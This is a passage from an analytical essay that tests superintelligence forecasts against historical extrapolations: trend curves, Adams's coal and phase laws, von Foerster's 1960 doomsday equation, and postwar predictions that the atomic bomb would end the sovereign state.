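# Whether the history of technology supports forecasts that superintelligence will overturn economic and state institutions

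## The forecast and the kinds of trend behind it

A superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It would go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some companies say they want to build a superintelligence. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls it a superintelligence research company before anything else. Philosophers, futurists and company leaders have long predicted that such a system would transform markets, law and the state, and many of them cite the history of technology and economic growth as evidence. Critics doubt that this history is enough to support the prediction.

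### What would change

The predictions are about institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and the bodies that enforce them, such as labour markets, courts and states.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) presents the boldest economic version of the forecast. In its scenario, AGI at first makes workers more productive, and they keep some of the gain. Later it replaces them, changing from a kind of labour into a form of capital that its owners can multiply without paying wages or bargaining with a union. Wages collapse, and economic power passes to whoever owns the systems.

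Kolt describes three roles that AI agents could take on in law. They become subjects of law in practice once they act on their own. For example, an agent that scrapes a website either respects or breaks the terms of service, whatever its legal status. They become consumers of law when they sign contracts and go to court over them. And they become producers and enforcers of law when they draft statutes, interpret them and write rulings. AI systems can already generate all these kinds of text, but how much authority the texts should have is a separate question.

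The forecasts disagree about whether AI will weaken or strengthen the state. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) presents autonomous AI as a source of power independent of law, which the state grows less and less able to govern. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make states more capable and end their need for citizens, who now pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the legal system.

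Overturning an institution means taking away its main function or changing who controls it. A government that founds an AI safety agency or taxes data centres changes its institutions without overturning them, and governments make changes like these all the time. Economic institutions would be overturned if wages stopped being the main income of most households. State institutions would be overturned if governments could no longer enforce their laws, or if they extended their power to do so far beyond what citizens can now check.

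The legal form of a measure is a poor guide to which of these has happened. Universal basic income is legally a tax and a transfer, and a small one would supplement wages much as child benefit does. But if most adults lived on it, the labour market as people know it would be gone. Kolt's agents raise the same difficulty. If courts can hold owners liable for what their agents do, which Kolt regards as an unsolved problem, contract law would continue much as before. But agents that wrote and enforced the rules would unsettle the legitimacy of law itself, which much legal theory grounds in law's human origins.

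### Three steps from a trend to an overturned institution

An argument that starts from a past trend and ends with overturned institutions has to make three steps:

1. A past trend, for example in computing power or world output, continues.
2. Its continuation yields superintelligence, or else explosive growth, meaning growth of world output about ten times faster than today's, often set at 30% a year or more.
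3. That outcome overturns institutions.

Even excellent evidence that a trend will continue may not show what will happen to institutions. Moore's law is the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years. The doubling went on for decades, and during that time most employees still drew wages and paid taxes to the same states. A perfect prediction of hardware growth in 1971 would not have included a forecast for labour markets or courts.

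Even careful statements of the case can leave out the step from technological change to institutional change. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2009 that a "posthuman" future depends on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence turning out to be feasible. Both conditions concern technology, and Bostrom thought each was likely but not certain.

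Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society, and they attribute some of the disagreement among forecasters to confusing these stages. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which Sarma and colleagues take to require economic deployment as well as capability, was 2116. Neither date deserves much trust, because the wording of a question can move such answers by ten to fifteen years and forecasts have since moved earlier. But that wording effect is too small to explain a gap of 69 years.

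The uncertainty also compounds with each step. Suppose that someone gives an 80% chance to the trend continuing, 70% to superintelligence if it does, and 50% to overturned institutions if superintelligence arrives. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. This covers only one route to the conclusion. Superintelligence might come from a breakthrough that did not follow from any earlier trend, and wages might collapse because of AI well short of superintelligence. A critic who refutes one step has therefore refuted the argument, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

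### Three curves that start alike

Whether a trend continues depends on what kind of trend it is, and three shapes dominate the debate.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If y is the quantity and k its growth rate, then dy/dt = ky, and the doubling time is constant. Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. A quantity that doubles every two years grows that much in twenty years.

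Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. Doubling times shrink, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic fit must fail before its final date. It can still describe growth with stronger positive feedback than an exponential allows.

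An S-curve, or logistic curve, rises towards a ceiling, L, according to the equation dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L). While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is very nearly exponential. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half of L, and slows after that.

In the table below, all three curves start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, compounded continuously. The exponential curve keeps growing at that rate. The hyperbolic curve's growth rate rises with its value, reaching about 10.7% after the first doubling (dy/dt = 0.1 × y^1.1). The S-curve levels off at 100.

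| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 9.31 | 7.08 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 35.4 | 17.3 |
| 50 | 148 | 1,024 | 61 |
| 100 | 22,026 | infinite | 99.6 |

At year 10 the quantity has nearly tripled, and the highest and lowest figures differ by about 6%, a gap that modest measurement errors would hide. By year 50 the hyperbolic figure is almost seventeen times the S-curve's, and by year 100 the three forecasts are completely different.

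Better data would not necessarily help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies what early observations can reveal about an S-curve, or sigmoid. If someone already knows that a process follows the logistic equation exactly, three error-free measurements are enough to fix the growth rate, the turning point and the ceiling. In practice nobody knows this. The paper constructs a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Below that halfway mark, curves with quite different ceilings coincide, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not tell them apart. The same problem can arise with sales of a new product. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if the rest of the population behaves differently, sales to enthusiasts contain no information about where total sales will level off.

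Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to put the turning point too close to the present. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 put the eventual worldwide total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million; a year later, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that. Part of the error comes from the fitting procedure. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make the bias worse.

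It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that rapid growth will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, along a path that looked exponential or even hyperbolic. The 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The same ambiguity affects today's most-cited AI curve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers found exponential growth since 2019, and when they tried an S-curve, it put the turning point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's later data and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, already in the past. They concede that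 the data alone can't rule out either shape. In a more elaborate version of their model, the forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, reports that the next model released overshot their curve. That counts against the early turning point but leaves open where growth will end. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) disputes the measurements themselves by refitting METR's data with other statistical models.

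### Four ways of arguing from the past

Extending a curve is one way of using history, and people often confuse it with others. Kokotajlo (2021) complained in *Taboo “Outside View”* that AI forecasters were using the phrase "outside view" for many different methods, giving all of them the good reputation that one had earned. Four methods matter for forecasts about institutions.

Extending a curve means projecting a measured series into the future. Much of its appeal is that it gives dates and numbers. But the series usually measures a technology or total output, so on its own it is evidence only about whether the trend will continue and perhaps what the trend will produce. There is no comparable series for how far a state has been overturned.

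Counting cases in a reference class means collecting past cases that resemble the new one and finding how often the outcome occurred. Suppose a historian lists twenty technologies that contemporaries expected to end the nation state, and none did. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the tally and gives the next technology a 1 in 22 chance, or about 5%. Kokotajlo had this method's reputation in mind, and it can be used to estimate the effect on institutions directly. Its weakness is that the estimate depends on which cases the historian lists. Another historian might count only technologies that replaced human labour across the whole economy, and end up with two cases or none.

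An analogy with a single episode is a looser argument than one from a reference class. Someone might argue, for example, that AI is like the printing press and that the press broke the authority of the Church. Kokotajlo describes analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with a small sample and weaker similarities. As a rough test, an argument is an analogy if AI differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, however many cases there are. Analogies can suggest what might happen but are a poor guide to how probable it is.

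Identifying a mechanism means naming the cause that produced past outcomes and asking whether it will operate again. Alexander's example for curves is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer who knew the limits of the last engine type, helped by an economist who saw that no country would pay for the next, could have predicted the stop, which would not have been visible from a line drawn through the earlier records. Kulveit and colleagues use a mechanism to argue about institutions. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to foster skilled and productive people, and it would have less reason to do so if it were funded by the profits of AI systems. This argument needs no curve, only the premise that AI can do the work. It can still mislead, because a real cause may be weak or offset by something else,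 and one would look to history to check.

In practice, forecasters mix the methods. A forecaster may extend a trend and add a causal reason for trusting that trend over others, which strengthens the argument but also gives critics a more specific claim to dispute.

Critics say that forecasters cite technologies that transformed institutions and leave out those that did not. They also say that the forecasts rely on a single curve, extended far beyond its observed range.

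## 1904–1960: Henry Adams's coal curve and von Foerster's population equation

In 1904, long before computers, the American historian Henry Adams forecast a transformed society by extending a single curve, for coal. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students did the same with world population in 1960. The dates they predicted have passed, so both forecasts can be compared with what happened.

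### Coal as a measure of society

In *A Law of Acceleration*, which he dated 1904, Adams looked for a number to measure the speed of social change. He chose coal output because he thought people in the nineteenth century had agreed to measure their progress by it. By his rough reckoning, the power obtained from the world's coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings make a 64-fold rise in power, which implies that tonnage rose only 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

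Adams checked the rate against steamships. In 1905 a traveller could cross the ocean on a ship with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

Adams had no statistics for the years before 1820, so he guessed that power had doubled every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century, and perhaps at a similar rate as far back as 1400. He wrote that the exact period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. But doubling every ten years is exponential growth at a constant rate of about 7% a year. If acceleration means shrinking doubling times, Adams's only evidence for it was the slower rates he had assumed for centuries without data.

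Adams still predicted large changes. If the pace since 1800 continued, he wrote, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. He expected bombs to double in force and number every ten years. He thought wireless telegraphy or airships might require people to reconstruct society, and that one more generation of acceleration would require "a new social mind". But he did not say what would happen to any particular court, parliament or market, and although he had some evidence for the trend, he had almost none about how it would affect institutions.

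Adams also could not tell how the acceleration would end. If the mind behaved like a comet near the sun, it would swing into a new equilibrium or break up. If it behaved like an explosive, it would soon settle down, and if it behaved like a plant, it would reach the limits of its growth. The plant's growth follows an S-curve, though Adams did not use the term. An older generation, including the philosopher John Stuart Mill, had expected a stationary period after the burst of new power. Adams thought the discovery of radium had proved them wrong, because energy now looked inexhaustible.

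At Adams's rate, coal power would have doubled ten times in the twentieth century, a 1,024-fold increase. Adams put the coal output of the United States at 300 million tons or more, and American mines produced a little over a billion tons in 2000, less than two doublings. Even if engineers had learned to get ten times as much power from each ton, coal power would have risen only about 35-fold. Adams did expect new forces to appear, and oil, gas and nuclear power grew alongside coal. But if the acceleration depended on these new sources, coal output could no longer measure it.

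### The rule of phase

Adams tried to be more precise in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he finished on 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Henry's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams took the idea from the chemist Willard Gibbs, who had worked out when a substance changes phase, as when ice melts or water boils. Adams treated human thought as a substance that also passes abruptly from one phase to the next.

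Adams distinguished four phases that mattered for his forecast. A religious phase lasted until about 1600, and a mechanical phase, the age of Galileo, Descartes and the steam engine, ran from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would follow, and then an ethereal one, named after the ether, the medium that physicists of the time believed carried light. He expected thought in the ethereal phase to become pure mathematics.

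Gibbs's rule relates measurable quantities such as temperature and pressure. Adams proposed historical equivalents for them but never measured any. His dates come from a separate assumption that he called the law of squares. It holds that the average motion of thought in each phase is the square of its motion in the phase before, as in the series 6, 36, 1,296. He applied the same rule to time, so each phase lasts, in years, the square root of the one before. If the mechanical phase took 300 years, the religious phase before it must have taken 90,000. The electric phase after it would last 17.3 years (Adams wrote "about seventeen years and a half") and end in 1917. The ethereal phase would then last about 4.2 years, ending in 1921 and bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities".

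Adams's arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the year the mechanical phase ends. He considered three possible years, and the middle row of the table shows his main calculation. He gave "about 2025" for the last row. He mentioned 1870, when the dynamo came into use, as a possible end of the phase but did not work out the consequences.

| Mechanical phase | End of electric phase | End of ethereal phase |
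|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 1886 | 1890 |
| 1600–1900 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 1600–2000 | 2020 | 2024 |

If the mechanical phase ended in 1870, thought would have reached its limit nineteen years before Adams finished the essay. He called the effect of an extra century on the last term negligible. The extra century does lengthen the final phase by only a few months, but it moves the end date by more than a hundred years. The date "about 2025" is close to the present only because 2000 was chosen as the end of the mechanical phase.

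A worse problem is that the rule gives different end dates in different units, which a real law of history would not do. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The next root is about eight months, so the series ends in 1905. Counted in centuries, the mechanical phase lasts 3, the electric phase 1.73 and the ethereal phase 1.32, so the series ends in about 2205.

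Unlike hyperbolic growth, the series also does not converge on a date. Repeated square roots of 300 shrink towards 1 but never go below it, so further phases could continue forever, each lasting a little more than a year. Thought reaches its limit in 1921 only because Adams's list of phases stops there.

It is hard to tell how seriously Adams meant the dates. He offered the calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left it to physicists to supply proper values. His brother Brooks recalled that Henry loved to startle people with paradoxes but was intensely serious about his philosophy. Adams made one historical observation about institutions, which was that society had passed from religious to mechanical thinking without fully realising it, except through slow social and political revolutions. If institutions respond that slowly to a change of phase, it is hard to see how they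 could respond to one that lasts four years.

### A population that grows faster the larger it gets

Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had better data than Adams and proposed a cause for their curve. Their paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960.

Researchers who studied animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. Under that assumption, population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his students thought humans might be an exception. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hunger, disease and other dangers. The growth rate would then rise with the number of people. The economist Michael Kremer later built a related model in which larger populations produce more ideas.

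The model starts from the exponential equation, dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a its growth rate. Instead of holding a constant, the paper made it rise with population, as a₀ × N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. Solving the equation gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, K is another constant and t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. To find K, k and t₀, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and chose the values that fitted them best. They got K = 179 billion, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average (as a root mean square).

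Because k is close to 1, a population twice as large grows about twice as fast. The doubling time is always about half the time remaining until t₀, or 33 years in 1960 and 17 years in 1993.

The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the choice of 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports Cohen's point that the paper gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The range therefore runs from 2021 to 2032, so an uneventful 13 November could not have refuted the equation. Population figures had already refuted it long before then.

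### What the equation gives

The table compares the equation with the United Nations' 2024 estimates, in billions. The equation's figures use the calendar year as t.

| Year | Equation | UN estimate | Error of equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | +12% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | +237% |

Even with t₀ at the late end of its error range and the other constants unchanged, the equation gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020, almost twice the true number.

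The earlier rows are more surprising because the equation was too low in 1980 and 1990, and population stayed ahead of its curve until about 1994. Accounts of the equation tend to describe it as accurate until population fell behind it. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), adapted from an article by the historian Alan MacEachern, credits it with better projections than most demographers managed in the 1970s and 1980s, and puts the turn at around 1993.

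Growth rates explain why. The equation's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.55% in 1963. Actual growth peaked that year at about 2.3%, according to an ABC News report cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). During the 1960s boom, the real population moved ahead of the equation's, and the gap took decades to close. Between 1980 and 1990 the equation's population grew by 2.4% a year and the real one by 1.8%. The equation's accuracy around 1990 was therefore partly luck, because it was growing too fast from a starting point that was too low, and for a while the two errors cancelled out.

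Writers disagree about when the equation failed, partly because growth rates and population totals give different dates. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the widening gap to the late 1970s, fifteen years before MacEachern's turning point. Actual and predicted growth rates had diverged by about 1980, and the totals crossed in the 1990s. For forecasting, the earlier date matters more, because a wrong growth rate soon produces a wrong total.

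### Why growth slowed

Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) cites the demographer Dean Spears, who attributes the mid-century population boom more to falling deaths, especially among children, than to rising births. Better health care and nutrition helped more newborns survive. But death rates cannot keep falling at the same pace once most children survive.

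Birth rates then fell, and SciTechDaily puts today's global rate at slightly less than half that of 1960. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children, which they did. bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026) reports that world population growth had dropped below 1% a year by 2020. The equation required growth of more than 14% that year.

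The authors were right that human cooperation could reduce the dangers that check other species, since it produced medicine and better food supplies. But they wrongly assumed that this benefit would keep making the population grow faster. For most of the 2,000 years they covered, larger populations did grow faster. Cohen's verdict, according to Último Segundo, is that von Foerster's analysis appeared just as it stopped being valid. Nobody in 1960 could have known that the growth rate would peak three years later. After the 1960s, the population kept rising while its growth rate fell, reversing the relationship at the centre of the model.

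DV's *Ástæðan fyrir því að þrír vísindamenn spáðu árið 1960 heimsendi í dag* (2026), an Icelandic news report, points out that population doubling times could not shrink indefinitely because a pregnancy lasts nine months. But this biological limit is a poor explanation for why the curve failed in the twentieth century, because humans can reproduce much faster than they did at the 1963 peak.

### A warning, a joke or a prediction

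The paper's subtitle made a conditional forecast that population would approach infinity if it grew as it had for two millennia. Its closing pages called for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat-like control to hold population at a chosen level. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, that meant cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family. Birth rates have since fallen by roughly that much, though mostly because families chose to have fewer children.

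Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to forecast a self-regulating system by assuming that its past behaviour will continue. He also wanted people to limit population growth before the planet's resources limited it. Rocha was responding to "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall that *Science* published in 2026. By Rocha's account, Birchenall covers the model's originality, successes and eventual failure but misses the joke. The two may disagree less than that suggests, since Birchenall told ABC News, as IBTimes UK reports, that the projection was a provocative warning and not a literal prophecy.

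MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and is less sure that anyone can tell what he intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he never broke character in public. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", he defended it. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* describes how von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter, then hurried to revise it when he learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke.

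The archive also holds a letter in which a woman in Nova Scotia told von Foerster that women would soon solve the population problem if the law and their doctors let them decide how many children to have. He replied that he agreed with all she said. MacEachern suggests that he may have been counting on this kind of freedom rather than compulsion, but admits that the exchange does not settle the matter.

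Other people took the equation at face value, whatever von Foerster intended. According to SciTechDaily, a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides. It also appeared in a United States Supreme Court abortion case in 1971. People interested in AI later revived it, partly through a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander that is also an episode of the SSC Podcast (2019).

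Reading the paper as a warning changes how one should judge its authors, but not how one should judge the curve as a forecast. If von Foerster expected people to bring growth under control, he expected the equation to fail, and nothing in the equation indicated when or how it would.

### Fitting the curve again

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko returned to the equation with newer data, covering 10,000 BCE to 2023. He explains that a simple way to see hyperbolic growth is to plot 1 divided by the population over time. If growth is hyperbolic, the points fall along a straight line, which reaches zero in the year when the population would become infinite.

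His data show two such stretches with different slopes. Population followed a slower curve until about 1700 and then a faster one, which reaches infinity in 2030, close to the 1960 result. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels, and supports this with a linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. That relation is only weak evidence about the cause, because two quantities that both rise for three centuries can be correlated without one causing the other.

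The break in the curve undermines one of the more impressive claims in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and his students calculated that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the evidence of her time. But Yakovenko's slower curve, which fits the period before 1700, becomes infinite only in 3130. A forecaster at Elizabeth's court with good data and the right kind of curve would have missed by over a thousand years, because the process changed a century later.

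Yakovenko places the end of hyperbolic growth after 2000. His own constants suggest it ended earlier, since the faster curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, more than a third too many. To fit the recent slowdown, he adds a term that replaces the point of infinite population with a peak, and he predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then decline. This is another extrapolation, and it is fragile because the World Bank series he uses had already reached 8.06 billion in 2023 and would pass his maximum in 2026 at growth of just 0.8% a year. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to bzh.life.

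The 1960 equation shows only that a curve can fit two thousand years of estimates and still fail within a few decades if the process that produced them changes. The long record didn't help because most of it came from before the change. But the case gives sceptics no way to predict when a curve will bend. According to DV, Harold Dorn criticised the equation in 1962 and predicted that events would soon discredit it. It did eventually fail, but its totals stayed within about 11% of the true figures for another thirty years.

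## 1945–2006: Forecasts that the atomic bomb and the internet would end the sovereign state

A sovereign state has supreme authority over its own territory and answers to no higher power. In the half century after 1945, the atomic bomb and then the internet convinced serious people that such states would not last. They argued that the bomb would stop states from protecting their people, and that the internet would stop them from enforcing their laws and collecting their taxes. They based their forecasts on these mechanisms, whereas Adams and von Foerster had extended a curve.

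### One world or none

In early 1946 the Federation of American Scientists, a new group that included many of the bomb's builders, put together a one-dollar paperback called *One World or None*. According to TIME's *World War III Preview*, its 17 contributors included five Nobel prizewinners as well as generals and commentators. The book sold more than 100,000 copies.

The physicist Louis Ridenour argued in *One World or None* (1946) that no defence could stop every atomic bomb. Two other physicists, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, estimated that any of several determined countries could build a bomb in about five years. The American monopoly would therefore be short, and every city's safety would then depend on the restraint of foreign governments. Albert Einstein saw only one way out, a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war.

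The technical part of this forecast was right, and if anything too cautious. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three and a half years after the book came out.

Einstein believed that powerful sovereign states would sooner or later fight, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. He thought the atomic bomb had not created this problem but had made it more urgent, because future wars between these states would be nuclear. He proposed that the United States and Britain invite the Soviet Union to write the first draft of a world constitution, which one American, one Briton and one Russian would then negotiate. The resulting government would control all military matters. TIME's *Einstein on Politics* objected that the bomb's only real secret was the manufacturing process, which other countries would soon work out.

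The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted a world government. In "The Future of Mankind" (1950) he wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would unify the world and hold all the major weapons. None of them had happened by 2000. Russell's exception for the unforeseeable does not excuse the forecast's failure, because the armed standoff between sovereign states that followed had already begun when he wrote.

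Einstein and Russell's argument concerned what lasting safety required. To turn it into a prediction, they also had to assume that states would either do what their safety required or perish fairly soon. Governments tested the first half of that assumption within months.

### The Baruch Plan

The American plan for international control began with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. They thought inspectors could not police national atomic industries, because the same mines and plants serve both power stations and bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. If a country then seized a plant on its territory, other countries would see it and have perhaps a year to react before the first bomb was ready.

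The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and he said that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent.

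The danger of the bomb made a world authority attractive but also hard to set up, because each government had reason to fear going first. If the Soviet Union opened its territory to the authority while the Americans kept their bombs, it would expose itself to the only nuclear power. If the Americans disarmed first, they would have to trust a closed country not to build a bomb in secret. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945.

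### Herz and the hard shell

The political scientist John Herz gave the most careful argument that the bomb had undermined the state. His essay *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) argues that, in the long run, people accept the authority of whatever unit can protect them. Castles and walled towns provided this protection until gunpowder made them useless. The territorial state then took over, with fortresses on its frontiers and an army behind them. Herz called this defended frontier the state's "hard shell".

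Next he argued that the legal idea of sovereignty grew out of this physical fact. He relied on the philosopher Leibniz, for whom a ruler was sovereign if he could compel his subjects and nobody could compel him except by war. In practice, Leibniz considered a prince sovereign if no superior had the right to station troops in his territory. International law changed accordingly. The jurist Grotius, writing during the wars of religion, allowed a ruler to intervene abroad to defend another ruler's oppressed subjects. Barely fifty years later, Pufendorf rejected such intervention because it violated the other sovereign's exclusive jurisdiction.

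Borders then began to protect states less. Blockades could starve a country without crossing its frontier, propaganda could win over its citizens, and bombers could fly over its army. People had long foreseen attack from the air. Herz quotes Benjamin Franklin, who watched a balloon rise over Paris in 1783 and wondered which prince could afford enough troops to guard against ten thousand men descending from the clouds. Franklin hoped the invention might convince rulers of the folly of war.

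In Herz's view, nuclear weapons completed the process because they bypassed the shell altogether. A superpower could destroy any rival but could not prevent its own destruction. Herz doubted that deterrence, the threat to retaliate, could replace the lost protection. Even if both sides want to avoid a suicidal war, neither can be sure that the other will behave rationally, so each has to allow for an irrational attack. Each must then allow for the other side doing the same, and because this second-guessing never ends, Herz concluded that sane calculation was no longer possible.

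Herz was more cautious than Einstein about what would replace the sovereign state. He said its meaning and function had become doubtful, but he named no successor. Three decades later, in *On Human Survival*, Herz (1988) listed world government among the utopian demands he was not making.

### Herz changes his mind

Eleven years after the essay, Herz (1968) withdrew much of it in *The Territorial State Revisited*. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, reports that Herz now called the earlier piece somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality". One reason was that intercontinental missiles could reach their targets from home, so the superpowers had less need for bases on their allies' soil. By Leibniz's test, the troops and bombers stationed there had left those allies less than sovereign.

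Herz also cited nationalism and the difficulty of using nuclear force. Newly independent colonies claimed the right to govern themselves, and powers that dared not use their largest weapons struggled to impose their will even on weak countries. The United Nations had 82 members at the end of 1957 and 126 at the end of 1968. Few of the new states could have defended themselves against a great power, yet their citizens and other governments accepted them as states. Their acceptance counts against the first step of the 1957 argument. Physical protection is one reason people accept a state's authority, but a state that can no longer provide it can keep their allegiance for other reasons.

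Herz retracted his forecast only in part. He described many new states as artificial and unviable, and he feared it was almost too late for the new territoriality to take hold. The alternative, he wrote, was "genuine, raw chaos". He still did not expect a supranational order. In another piece from the same period, he described a general acceleration of society, an idea that Stirk traces partly to Henry Adams.

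### What the bomb did to the state

Deterrence lasted longer than Herz's reasoning suggested it could. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz's explanation was that states going to war with conventional weapons may hope to win, but states that can each retaliate after a nuclear attack have to worry about being annihilated. Diskaya, in *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma*, quotes Waltz's conclusion that deterrence is the major cause of peace between great powers. If Waltz is right, leaders can leave Herz's endless regress unsolved as long as they recognize that every possible answer to it is terrible.

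But the long peace is weaker evidence than it looks, and Russell may still prove right about the danger even though he was wrong about his deadline. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons for the 77 years since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 5% a year, it would be about 2%. The record makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is consistent with a 1% risk, which would probably bring a nuclear war within another century. Deudney (2024) warns in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that a large nuclear war might drive humanity to extinction.

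The one-world writers were also right that states could not carry on as before, but they missed that the bomb would make governments more powerful at home. While diplomats debated the Baruch Plan, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the federal government ownership of the material for bombs and made information about their design secret from the moment anyone produced it. An American president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress or a court, and a missile that arrives in half an hour leaves no time to ask for it. The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that this authority changed the whole presidency. Citizens can check nuclear command less than any other part of the modern state, although voters still choose the president.

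### A place without borders

On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed a law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The same day, John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty over cyberspace and no means of enforcement that its inhabitants had reason to fear. He wrote that property law dealt with matter, which cyberspace did not contain, and that nobody could keep order there by physical force because its inhabitants had no bodies.

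The United States Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997, so this part of the internet's freedom came from a state institution applying the state's own constitution.

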